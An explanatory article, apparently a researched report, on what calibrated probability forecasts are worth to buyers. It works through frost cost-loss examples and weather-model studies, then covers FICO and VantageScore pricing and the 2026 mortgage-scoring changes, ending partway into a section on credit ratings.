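# What markets pay for calibrated probability forecasts in weather, insurance, credit and finance

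## What a probability forecast is worth to someone who must decide

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event, such as a 30% chance of frost tonight, instead of a yes or no. Lenders buy estimates of how likely a borrower is to default, insurers buy estimates of what a hurricane could cost them, and electricity traders buy estimates of tomorrow's wind. The buyers must then decide how to act on these estimates.

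That arrangement has drawn interest from people who work on AI safety. Some of them, including Yoshua Bengio in his Scientist AI proposal, argue for building a non-agentic predictor, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and takes no actions of its own. They expect it to be safer than an AI that pursues goals in the world. A developer who builds only predictors gives up whatever agents would have earned, so it matters how much prediction alone can earn. The existing forecast industries are the best evidence on that. Before asking what their customers pay, we need a way to work out what a forecast is worth to them.

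### Calibration, resolution and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Frost should occur on about 30% of the nights given a 30% chance of it. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) calls calibration a natural minimum requirement. One benefit is that a user can rely on a calibrated probability without knowing what information the forecaster had.

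Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. Where frost strikes on 10% of nights, someone who announces "10%" every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide on which nights to take precautions. These forecasts lack resolution, which is how far the probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. A calibrated forecaster with the greatest possible resolution would announce only 0% or 100%.

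Forecasters use proper scoring rules to grade both qualities at once. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. The standard example for yes/no events is the Brier score, which *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

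Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The rule is therefore proper, because the forecaster gets the lowest, and best, expected score by stating q. If the rule used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would do best by stating 0%.

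In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three questions: whether forecasts match the forecaster's own judgment, whether they match what happens, and whether anyone benefits from using them. Scoring rules deal with the first two, but the third depends on the user's circumstances.

### The cost-loss rule and a frost example

Suppose that protecting against an event costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. If the event has probability p, the preventable loss without protection is pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C < pL, that is, when p is greater than C/L, which is called the cost-loss ratio.

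In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) credit this cost model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. They also state that when a forecast is calibrated, no threshold for acting on it does better than the user's own cost-loss ratio. So the user can apply that ratio to the forecast without knowing anything about the weather or telling the forecaster their costs.

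Take an invented orchard where frost strikes on 10% of nights. Protecting it for a night costs $20,000, and an unprotected frost destroys $100,000 of fruit, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.2. With no forecast, the grower knows only the 10% average, which is below 0.2, and therefore never protects. The average cost is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000 a night. (Protecting every night would cost $20,000.)

Now suppose the grower gets a calibrated forecast that gives a 40% chance of frost on a fifth of nights and 2.5% on the rest. The grower protects on the 40% nights, which costs $4,000 when averaged over all nights. On the other nights, frost damages the unprotected orchard 2.5% of the time, which adds an average of $2,000, for a total of $6,000 a night. A perfect forecast would reduce the total to $2,000, because the grower would protect only on the 10% of nights with frost.

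Meteorologists summarise this as relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

relative economic value = (cost without forecast − cost with forecast) / (cost without forecast − cost with perfect forecast)

A forecast's relative value is the amount it saves a user, compared with knowing only the average rate, divided by the amount a perfect forecast would save. Here that is ($10,000 − $6,000) / ($10,000 − $2,000), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the forecast is no better than knowing the average rate. To convert relative value to money, a user multiplies it by what a perfect forecast would save them, which here gives 0.5 × $8,000 = $4,000. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), a technical memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is an early account of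 the measure.

The same forecast can be worth nothing to the orchard next door. Suppose the neighbour's protection costs $50,000, for a ratio of 0.5. Neither 40% nor 2.5% reaches that, so the neighbour never protects, with or without the forecast. A grower who can protect for $2,000 should do so every night, even at 2.5%, so the forecast doesn't change that decision either. Only growers with ratios between 0.025 and 0.4 gain. The relative value is highest, at two-thirds, for a grower whose ratio is 0.1, the average rate of frost, because without a forecast, protecting and not protecting have the same expected cost for that grower.

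Miscalibration can also wipe out the value. Suppose the forecaster separates the nights just as well but announces 15% when the true probability is 40%. The first grower compares 15% with 0.2, never protects, and is back to $10,000 a night. A grower with a ratio of 0.1 loses nothing, because 15% still triggers protection on the right nights. The error hurts only users with ratios between 0.15 and 0.4. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the Brier curve, a chart of loss against the user's cost ratio, which shows where such losses occur. Errors in the other direction can be worse than having no forecast. If the forecaster announced 25% on the nights that deserve 2.5%, the first grower would protect every night and pay $20,000, twice the cost of ignoring the forecast.

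A grower with good records could correct for this by checking how often frost had followed a 15% forecast, finding that it was 40% of the time, and acting on that figure instead. Flores and colleagues point out that choosing the best probability at which to act on a badly calibrated forecast amounts to recalibrating it. But that takes a long record, and it leaves customers doing work they were presumably paying to avoid.

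Finally, suppose the forecaster drops the numbers and announces only whether frost is more likely than not. Since 40% is less than half, the announcement is "no frost" every night, and its value is again zero. Yet it is correct 90% of the time, whereas treating the 40% nights as frost nights, which saves the grower $4,000, is correct only 86% of the time. Flores and colleagues explain that accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is the right measure only for a user whose cost-loss ratio is exactly 0.5. When they had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

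A forecaster who knew the first grower's ratio could issue a simple alert on the 40% nights, and the grower would lose nothing, but other users need different alerts. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's statement that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

### Why a better score may be worth nothing to a given user

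The frost forecast has a Brier score of 0.0675, against 0.09 for announcing 10% every night. The proportional improvement, called the Brier skill score, is 0.25, which is half the forecast's relative economic value of 0.5.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) proves that the Brier skill score of an ideally calibrated forecast is an average over imaginary users whose triggers for action are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user's score is the share of events they catch minus the share of non-events that set off a false alarm. In the orchard, anyone with a trigger between 2.5% and 40% catches 80% of frosts and protects needlessly on 13.3% of frost-free nights, which gives a score of two-thirds. Everyone else scores zero. The useful range covers 0.375 of the scale, so the average is two-thirds of 0.375, or 0.25. The Brier score therefore gives a user who acts at 90% the same weight as one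 who acts at 5%, even if nobody in the market has a trigger near 90%.

Flores and colleagues show that another proper score, the logarithmic score, puts more weight on extreme ratios. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and its weighting makes it well suited to rare disasters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) shows that it also measures the returns of someone betting in proportion to the forecast. Flores and colleagues propose a Brier score averaged only over the range of ratios that real users plausibly have.

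So a forecaster can improve the score without helping a particular customer. Suppose better data let the forecaster split the 40% nights into two equal groups, one with a 60% chance of frost and one with 20%. The Brier skill score rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The first grower, whose ratio is 0.2, gains nothing, because protecting on a 20% night costs as much as the expected loss. The neighbour, whose protection costs $50,000, had no use for the old forecast but now protects on the 60% nights and saves an average of $1,000 a night.

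A forecast with a better expected score can still leave a user worse off. *Probability Contracts* (2026) reports a test on language models that gave different probabilities for the same event when queried in different ways. Averaging two such answers always improves the expected Brier score over picking one of them at random, but it raised the user's loss in 3 of the study's 20 combinations of model and cost.

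### Measured value in weather forecasts

Researchers have measured relative economic value most often in weather forecasting. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) modified Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into one forecast, to produce an ensemble forecast. An ensemble is a set of simulations from slightly different starting points or models, whose spread gives probabilities. Theirs has 49 members, so if ten of them show extreme cold, the probability is about 20%. They tested both versions against weather-station records for 2018, treating the single forecast as a yes or no. The events were temperatures and winds beyond the local 10th or 90th percentile, so the average rate was about one in ten, as in the orchard.

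These are the cost-loss ratios at which each version had any value, one day ahead:

| Event | Single forecast | 49-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually warm | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Unusually cold | 0.05 to 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Unusually windy | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.25 |

For temperature, the ensemble helped a wider range of users at both ends, and its peak relative value was 0.68 to 0.71, against 0.47 for the single forecast. The ensemble's average temperature forecast was no more accurate than the single forecast at that lead time, so the extra value came from the spread. A yes/no forecast sets the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms for every user, while a probability lets a cautious user act on a 3% chance and a reluctant one wait for 80%. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's peak value had fallen to 0.05 or less, while the ensemble's was still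 about 0.26. For wind, the ensemble had the higher peak value (0.34 against 0.23), but users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 got value only from the single forecast.

The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because a sensible user of a single forecast would not wait for it to cross the threshold before acting. A grower who had learned how far the forecast tends to miss might protect whenever the predicted minimum was below 2°C, which amounts to making a crude probability forecast. Still, the direction of the result is what the cost-loss rule predicts. If probabilities are calibrated, a user who acts on them at their own cost-loss ratio does at least as well on average, whatever the ratio, as one who follows a yes/no call made from the same probabilities.

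Value also depends on how early the forecast arrives. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that predicts heavy rain from radar. In the United States results, its forecasts four and six hours ahead still had positive value over a broad range of ratios, while the value of the older methods was close to zero. The researchers tested the model on storm episodes they had selected, so the results show its value when severe weather is already present.

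Forecasts still do little for the most cautious users, whose loss in a disaster would be more than a hundred times the cost of precaution (a cost-loss ratio below 0.01) and who should therefore act on a probability of 1% or less. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the forecast vendor Salient, found that three leading systems all had little value for these users in forecasting extremes of rain, wind and upper-air pressure. Part of the difficulty is that the probability is the share of runs in which the event occurs, so an ensemble of 50 runs cannot give a value between zero and 2%.

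The invented orchard has a real counterpart. Kim, Yi and Seo (2026), in *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module...*, forecast freezing on leaf surfaces up to 12 hours ahead at 19 Korean stations. In the 2025–26 season their model reached a peak relative value of 0.638, against 0.605 for a standard machine-learning method. Adding readings from leaf sensors raised these to 0.722 and 0.710. The sensor readings therefore increased relative value by more than twice as much as the better algorithm did.

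Those figures are for the user whose cost-loss ratio suits the forecast best, and they cover every hour of the season, including long stretches when the ground stayed frozen. A grower cares most about when freezing begins, and the model was worse than a table of historical averages by month and hour at telling the onset of freezing from its end. Kim and colleagues describe their figures as retrospective estimates, not measured farm benefits. The other numbers above are also not measured benefits, because the calculation assumes a user who always follows the cost-loss rule.

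### Why price falls below value

A forecast's value is what it saves or earns its users, as distinct from the price its producer receives. The first grower would pay at most the $4,000 a night that the forecast saves, and the actual price is well below that for several reasons.

Relative economic value compares a forecast with the average rate, but real buyers compare it with what they can already get for free. If a public weather service gives everyone the 40% and 2.5% forecast, a company selling the sharper 60%, 20% and 2.5% version can't charge the first grower anything, because the free forecast already provides the full $4,000 a night that the sharper one is worth to that grower. The company can charge the neighbour at most $1,000 a night.

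A forecast is also easy to copy. If ten growers in a valley would each save $4,000 a night by using one, it is worth $40,000 a night in all, but one subscriber can phone the other nine with it. The seller can forbid this by contract, though a forecast passed on by word of mouth is hard to trace, and neighbors can see which orchards have their sprinklers running and do the same.

Buyers also have trouble judging a forecast's quality in advance. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Forecasters are better placed than most sellers of information, because they can publish last year's forecasts as a sample and keep tomorrow's back. But the sample helps only if buyers can judge the forecaster's skill from it.

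A buyer can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's skill from one forecast. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists among the standard complaints about probabilities that they "are never wrong". If the forecaster gives 40% and no frost comes, that was the likelier outcome anyway, and it shifts the odds by only 1.5 to 1 towards a rival who says 10% every night. Skill shows up only in the average over many nights. With the orchard's numbers, the good forecaster's lead in Brier score over the constant 10% reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after roughly 150 nights. Showing that the sharper version beats the ordinary one takes about 420. Both figures treat nights as independent, but cold spells last for days, so the real wait would be longer. A new forecaster with a small but real edge may have to work for years before a careful buyer has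 grounds to pay for it, and for events that happen once a decade the record may never be long enough.

The last reason applies where buyers of a forecast compete with one another. A frost warning protects an orchard just as well when everyone in the valley has it, but the fruit may sell for less. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that after the spring frost of 2023 damaged the Korean crop, apple prices in early 2024 were 109% higher than a year before, and pear prices 148% higher. A grower who alone had saved the harvest would have sold at those prices, but if every grower had saved theirs, there would have been no shortage. The effect is stronger for a trader, who has no orchard to protect and earns money from the forecast only while the market price does not yet reflect it. Each additional trader who buys on the same information moves the price closer to the level the forecast implies.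 The seller therefore has to choose between many subscribers, who reduce one another's advantage, and a few who will pay more because nobody else has the forecast.

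## Consumer credit scores: FICO and VantageScore

When someone in the United States applies for a mortgage, a car loan or a credit card, the lender usually buys a credit score, a three-digit number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The best known is the FICO Score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation (now generally called FICO) introduced in 1989. Its main rival, VantageScore, belongs to the three national credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, which collect records of how people handle their debts. For decades most mortgage lenders had little choice but to buy FICO's score, until a regulator changed that in September 2026. What happened to FICO afterwards helps show how much of the score's price had been for the quality of its forecasts.

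### From a credit file to odds of default

A credit bureau's file on a borrower lists their accounts, balances, credit limits, missed payments and recent applications for credit. FICO's formula uses this file, but not the borrower's income, to calculate a score from 300 to 850. FICO has published approximate weights of 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loan types.

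FICO does not collect or store credit files. According to FICO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), lenders generally pay a bureau for each score, and the bureau pays FICO a fee. The bureaus are FICO's data source and main distributors, and they also own its rival, VantageScore. Contracts with the three bureaus brought in 60% of FICO's revenue in the nine months to June 2026. In October 2025, FICO began licensing its mortgage scores directly to the resellers who assemble credit reports for lenders, which allowed it to bypass the bureaus.

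Developers build a score from old files. They take the files as they stood on some past date and look up which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature of a file raised or lowered the odds. Credit scorers usually put the result on a scale where a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. On an invented scale, 20 points might double the odds, and 640 might mean that ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults:

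score = 640 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 10)

| Score | Borrowers who repay per default | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 660 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 680 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 700 | 80 | 1.2% |

A lender can't rely on such a table for long, because the odds at a given score change with the economy, the type of loan and the lender's customers. In a recession the odds might halve at every score, so that a score of 680 would mean a 4.8% chance of default. The scores would still rank borrowers as well as before, but every probability in the table would be wrong. Lenders therefore treat the score as a rank and work out the probabilities from their own repayment records. In the terms used for frost forecasts, FICO supplies the resolution and the lender calibrates. Calibration is far easier for a bank with 100,000 loans than for a grower with one orchard, because the bank sees thousands of outcomes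 in a couple of years.

FICO also sells a Resilience Index, which partly addresses the problem of recessions by separating people with the same score according to how likely they are to keep paying under economic stress.

### What a score is worth to a lender

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan and five of them would default. Each default costs the lender $6,000, and each repaid loan earns $600. By the cost-loss rule, lending is profitable if more than ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults, which means a default probability below one in eleven, or 9.1%. A lender that knows only the average default probability of 5% lends to everybody. It earns 95 × $600 and loses 5 × $6,000, for a profit of $27,000.

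Now the lender buys a score and rejects the ten applicants who fall below its cutoff (640, on the invented scale). Three of the ten would have defaulted. The lender avoids $18,000 of losses and gives up $4,200 from the seven good borrowers it turns away. Profit rises by $13,800, or $138 per applicant, to $40,800. A perfect forecast would have raised profit by $30,000, so the relative economic value of the score is 0.46, close to that of the frost forecast in the orchard example.

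Lenders pay much less than $138. According to Ehsan (2026), in *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing*, mortgage lenders could choose in 2026 between paying FICO $10 per score and paying $4.95 plus a $33 fee for each funded loan. TransUnion has promised to sell VantageScore for $0.99 until December 2028. Here is what each would cost the invented lender, if it bought one score per applicant and all 90 accepted applicants took their loans:

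| Price | Cost for 100 applicants | Cost per applicant | Share of the $138 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, $10 per score | $1,000 | $10.00 | 7% |
| FICO, $4.95 plus $33 per funded loan | $3,465 | $34.65 | 25% |
| VantageScore, $0.99 per score | $99 | $0.99 | under 1% |

FICO's second price is a better deal only for a lender that ends up funding fewer than about 15% of the applicants it scores.

Mortgage lenders buy a score from each of the three bureaus, so the flat price comes to $30 for a single borrower. In January, brokers reported paying more than $200 for the combined three-bureau report (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*), so most of the bill is for the data and its delivery rather than the scores.

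The $138 overstates what a real lender gains, because it compares using the score with knowing nothing about the applicants. Real lenders also look at income, existing debts and their own records, and a lender that already has one good score gains little from a second. The choice between two scores depends on how much more accurate one is than the other. If the lender's ten rejections included one more defaulter and one fewer good borrower, it would gain $6,600. FICO's score costs $9.01 more than VantageScore's, or $9,010 per thousand applicants, so a lender that bears its own losses should pay the difference if FICO's score catches at least 1.4 more of the 50 defaulters in each thousand. If it had that small edge, FICO could fairly charge these lenders ten times what VantageScore does.

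### What FICO earns from scores and from decision software

FICO's Scores business took in $1.169 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up 27%. FICO (2025) attributed the last quarter's growth in sales to businesses mainly to a higher price for mortgage scores. The total also includes sales to consumers, some of whom pay to see their own scores.

Scores revenue grew faster in fiscal 2026. FICO's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the third quarter shows Scores revenue of $1.238 billion in nine months, more than in the whole previous year. FICO again gave the mortgage price as the main reason for the third quarter's growth, although lenders had also made more mortgages in the second quarter, when Scores revenue rose 60%. Ehsan gives only the company's total revenue for the final quarter, $657.0 million. If software brought in about $215 million, as it did in each of the previous two quarters,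 Scores earned about $440 million that quarter and around $1.68 billion for the year.

Ehsan also reports that FICO's revenue from mortgage originations rose 72% in that final quarter, even though the number of scores sold fell by a high single-digit percentage, so the average price nearly doubled.

FICO also sells software that helps businesses act on predictions, such as by deciding which accounts to open or which card payments to block as fraud. Its Software segment had revenue of $822 million in fiscal 2025, up only 3%. Stock Analysis' *Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO)* lists operating income of $1.03 billion for Scores and $247.7 million for Software, which works out to 88% and 30% of each segment's revenue.

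Those margins overstate the profitability of both businesses because FICO leaves some costs out of them. FICO's segment note, in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, lists share-based pay and various corporate charges among the costs it does not allocate. Judging by the company's overall operating income of $925 million, these costs came to about $350 million. Even if FICO had charged them all to Scores, that segment's margin would have been 58%, nearly twice that of Software.

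Part of the gap comes from lower production costs. Once the formula exists and the bureaus have the files, scoring one more applicant costs almost nothing, while software has to be installed, maintained and adapted to each customer. But low costs don't explain the price of scores. Products that are cheap to copy usually sell for very little once there is a competitor, yet FICO raised its mortgage price years after VantageScore appeared.

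### The changes of autumn 2026

The main reason is the way Americans finance homes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies regulated by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. When they buy a loan, they charge an upfront fee called a loan-level price adjustment, which depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The fee table used Classic FICO, the older version of the score that the mortgage industry has relied on for decades. Any lender that wanted to sell them loans therefore had to buy that score, even if it thought another forecast was better.

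FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, set out to change this. On May 1, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began a trial in which up to 50 lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead. Loans using VantageScore 4.0 grew from $8 million in April to about $4 billion in August, according to figures from the consulting firm Milliman in The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring* (2026).

On September 4 Pulte ordered the two companies to immediately accept VantageScore from all lenders. FICO's shares fell by about 20% in early trading (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). TransUnion's fell by about 9% and Equifax's by about 8%, even though both bureaus part-own VantageScore. Pulte had also announced that FHFA was seriously considering letting lenders buy reports from two bureaus instead of three. Each bureau stood to lose some of the sales the three-bureau rule had guaranteed,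 and that loss evidently mattered more to investors than a larger market for a $0.99 score.

At this point, lenders still had to subtract 20 points from a borrower's VantageScore before looking up the fee, so 720 on VantageScore counted as 700 on FICO. On September 28 FHFA announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would drop the deduction and use a single table for both scores, for loans that lenders delivered from October 1. FICO's shares fell 26.5% the next day, to $617.87. The company has roughly 21.6 million shares, so its market value fell by about $4.8 billion.

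Large lenders adopted VantageScore quickly. Rocket Mortgage made VantageScore its preferred score for eligible loans that it makes directly to consumers, and Pennymac introduced it across its business. By early October, the three largest lenders all offered it (Finkelstein 2026, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*). The company that runs VantageScore reports that the score's share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October. In dollars, that was an increase from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion, while total mortgage volume fell by 29% (Rodriguez 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

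These are the seller's own figures, and they are hard to reconcile with an earlier one. VantageScore's reported share was more than 9% during the trial but 5% in September, when every lender gained access. The two percentages probably count different sets of loans. The October rise is too large for that difference to explain, but the starting point may be uncertain.

FICO responded by offering to hold its wholesale price at $10 through 2027 for lenders that join its Preferred Program, and it added a newer score, FICO 10T, to the package. It also announced that it would cut about 15% of its workforce. On November 4 it reported results that beat analysts' estimates but declined to forecast fiscal 2027, because it was switching to individually negotiated prices and had not finished the agreements. Its chief executive, Will Lansing, would not say whether the average price was going up or down.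 The shares closed that day at $701, 62% below their high of the past year.

### Accuracy and being required

The announcement that moved FICO's shares concerned fees, and neither scoring formula changed on September 28. So most of the value shareholders lost the next day had come from the rules rather than from any advantage in predicting defaults.

The price history supports the same conclusion. Pulte claims that FICO raised its price per score by 1,800% after 2020. For a $10 score, that implies a starting price of about 53 cents. Pulte was campaigning against the company, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but FICO's own filings confirm that higher mortgage prices drove its growth. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used Classic FICO throughout, so lenders who paid the increase did not get a better forecast. The rule requiring the score was already in force at the lower price, so FICO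 had the power to charge more long before it used that power much.

If the $0.99 that TransUnion charges is roughly the price of a usable credit score when lenders have a choice, then lenders pay about $9 of FICO's $10 because its score is required. In the quarter to September 2026, mortgages supplied 58% of Scores revenue, or about $255 million if the estimate above is right. At $0.99 a score, the same volume would have brought in about $25 million.

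This split may be too harsh on FICO. TransUnion also earns money from the credit report that comes with the score, so it can afford to sell VantageScore for less than an independent company could. FICO's long record also has some forecasting value. Investors have decades of data linking its scores to actual defaults and early repayments, including through the recession that followed the 2008 crisis, and they use it to calibrate their own models. Lenders pay for FICO partly because the next buyer of the loan already knows how to interpret the score.

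The fall in FICO's share price on September 29 is an imperfect measure too. If the 20-point deduction was about right, ending it made a VantageScore look better than an equally risky FICO score, which gave lenders a reason to switch. Investors were pricing in that advantage for VantageScore as well as FICO's loss of protection.

The rest of FICO's score business gives some idea of what buyers will pay when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not impose the choice. Excluding mortgages and sales to consumers, score revenue in the September quarter was about $125 million, or roughly $500 million a year, mostly from lenders such as card issuers and car finance companies. Even these lenders are not paying purely for accuracy. FICO lists capital requirements and credit agency ratings among the uses of its score, and a lender who plans to sell its car loans has to consider which score the buyers expect.

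Even at its highest prices, FICO charged well under the score's value in the invented example. It collected 7% of the gain at the flat price and 25% under the other plan, compared with less than 1% at the price implied for 2020.

### Choosing the higher of two scores

The lending example assumed that the lender loses money when a borrower defaults. A mortgage lender that sells its loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac passes most of that loss on to them. It cares instead about the fee, which falls as the score rises, so it has a strong reason to prefer the higher of two scores and little reason to prefer the more accurate one.

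A higher score can save a borrower far more than the score costs. Alex Elezaj of United Wholesale Mortgage described a borrower who moves to a better row of the fee table and saves half a percentage point, or $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. Rocket said that the borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved $1,600 on average at closing. Another United Wholesale Mortgage executive said the company had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. These are favorable cases that the lenders chose to publicize. Still, a lender who already has one score can spend another dollar to find out whether the other is higher, and The Korea Daily reports that United Wholesale Mortgage decided to obtain both and use the higher one.

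Taking the higher of the two scores produces a biased forecast even if each score is right on average. Suppose a borrower's record merits 700, and each score independently comes out 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal chances. The higher score is then 720 three times out of four and 680 otherwise, so it averages 710. If VantageScore also runs 20 points higher than FICO for the same borrower, as the old deduction implied, the average rises to 725. On the invented scale, those 25 extra points more than double the apparent odds of repayment.

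Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then collect too small a fee for the risk they guarantee. Investors in their securities don't bear the default losses directly, but they still want to know how risky the loans are, because a default on a guaranteed loan returns their money early. If investors and lenders come to expect that loans with a VantageScore are the ones where that score was flattering, they may charge more for all such loans, including those of borrowers who would have had the same score on either system. The Korea Daily warns that this could raise borrowing costs, the opposite of what Pulte intended. (Bond issuers, who choose and pay the agencies that rate them, have a similar incentive to look for a favorable opinion.)

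Score shopping also helps explain the November results. Lansing said that FICO had seen no significant loss of volume so far, although VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages had supposedly quadrupled. Both can be true if lenders buy the two scores together. Pennymac, for example, requires both scores for every borrower on the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders. In September, 37% of the conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore, far more than the share of loans that lenders sold on that basis, although part of the gap reflects the weeks between an application and the sale of the loan. FICO keeps its sale only as long as lenders want a second score to compare, so its price now depends on what that comparison is worth to them.

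Lansing responded to the new competition by arguing that VantageScore is priced too low for the risk it carries. FICO has an obvious interest in that argument, but the 20-point deduction lends it some support. Until late September, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treated a VantageScore of 720 as equivalent to a FICO score of 700. Pulte defended the single table as simpler, saying that two tables made no sense. Unless the original deduction was a mistake, the single table now applies the same fee to two levels of risk.

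However, Lansing's argument would not show that VantageScore is the worse forecast, because a 20-point difference in scale is easy to correct. A score that always runs 20 points high ranks borrowers exactly as well as one that doesn't, and a buyer can calibrate it by subtracting 20, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been doing.

### Which score predicts better

There is little independent evidence on how well the two scores rank borrowers, and most of the claims come from the sellers. FICO describes FICO 10T, which uses a longer history of each borrower's balances and payments, as the most predictive model available. Silvio Tavares, VantageScore's chief executive in September, called VantageScore 4.0 more predictive. The company says the score uses 400% more data than older models, but the amount of data does not measure accuracy.

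Once reports that VantageScore can also score about 33 million more adults than FICO's Classic or 10T models. This advantage is separate from ranking people better. A lender with no score for an applicant may have to use an average or reject them, so even a mediocre score could be valuable. It is unclear whether the score would be as reliable for people with thin or inactive files as for everyone else.

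The closest thing to an outside comparison comes from Milliman, which found, according to The Korea Daily, that loans with a VantageScore during the trial carried interest rates up to 0.2 percentage points higher than FICO loans in similar score brackets. If the 20-point deduction already applied to those loans, it may explain the difference, because a borrower with a 720 VantageScore would have paid the fee of someone with a 700 FICO score. The result is consistent with the same number meaning more risk on VantageScore, but because it compares interest rates rather than defaults, it can't show which score is better at sorting good borrowers from bad.

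Supporters of the change also cite a study by Deep Future Analytics, which estimated that full adoption of VantageScore would save the mortgage market more than $930 million in the first year. The study is independent according to Once, but Rodriguez describes what appears to be the same estimate as an analysis that VantageScore published. The projected savings come from competition and lower origination costs, so they are not evidence of greater accuracy.

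An analyst could compare the scores directly by taking loans for which both exist, waiting two years, and counting how many of the defaulters each score had placed among the riskiest tenth of borrowers. In the invented example, a lender needs FICO to catch 1.4 more defaulters per thousand applicants to justify its higher price. If each score caught about six defaulters per thousand that the other missed, it would take about 25,000 applicants for a difference of 1.4 per thousand to stand out from chance at two standard errors. Few small lenders could run that test, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy enough loans to run it many times.

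Lenders and investors may soon be able to make part of the comparison themselves. In December 2025 FICO said it had agreed terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to release historical FICO 10T data for them to analyze. On November 24, 2026, FHFA published a timetable for bringing 10T into the mortgage system, with full adoption planned for September 2028. Until then, lenders selling to the two companies can choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO, which FICO itself considers less predictive than 10T.

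## Credit ratings and default-probability models for companies

A bank can calibrate a consumer credit score on its own records because it sees thousands of defaults. There are far fewer large companies, and a typical lender rarely sees a financially strong one default. Lenders and bond investors therefore buy default estimates from firms that have tracked thousands of companies for decades.

Rating agencies, the largest of which are Moody's and S&P, sell letter grades. The borrowing company pays for its grade, and anyone can look it up. Rules and contracts also refer to these grades. For example, insurers usually have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, and many bond funds promise to buy only higher-rated ones. Quantitative vendors sell explicit probabilities, such as a 0.4% chance that a company will default within a year, to the banks and investors who use them. The best-known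 product is EDF (expected default frequency), which Moody's acquired in 2002 when it bought the San Francisco company KMV.

### What a letter grade means

S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, which means the company has defaulted. Investors call BBB- and above "investment grade" and everything lower "speculative grade". S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines the grades in words, describing a AAA company's capacity to pay its debts as "extremely strong" and a BBB company's as "adequate". S&P presents its ratings as a ranking, and S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) warns that they "do not imply a specific probability of default". Bankers still often treat the past default rate for each grade as its probability of default.

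Moody's also ranks borrowers, but its ratings are opinions of relative credit risk that reflect both the likelihood of default and the loss investors would then suffer (Moody's, 2023, *Rating Symbols and Definitions*). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which can differ greatly between bonds from the same borrower. When the Australian lender AxsessToday defaulted in 2018, holders of its secured bonds got all their money back, while holders of an unsecured bond got about 34% (Sheridan, 2026, *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*). If the chance of default had been 2%, the expected loss would have been zero on the secured bonds and 1.3% on the unsecured one.

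One practical reason the agencies don't promise a probability is that the default rate at a given grade varies widely with the economy. Of the companies S&P rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007, 10.87% in 2009 and 0.86% in 2010. If the grade had stood for a fixed probability, S&P would have had to downgrade most of these companies and then upgrade them again within three years. A downgrade can force some investors to sell, so many investors prefer stable grades.

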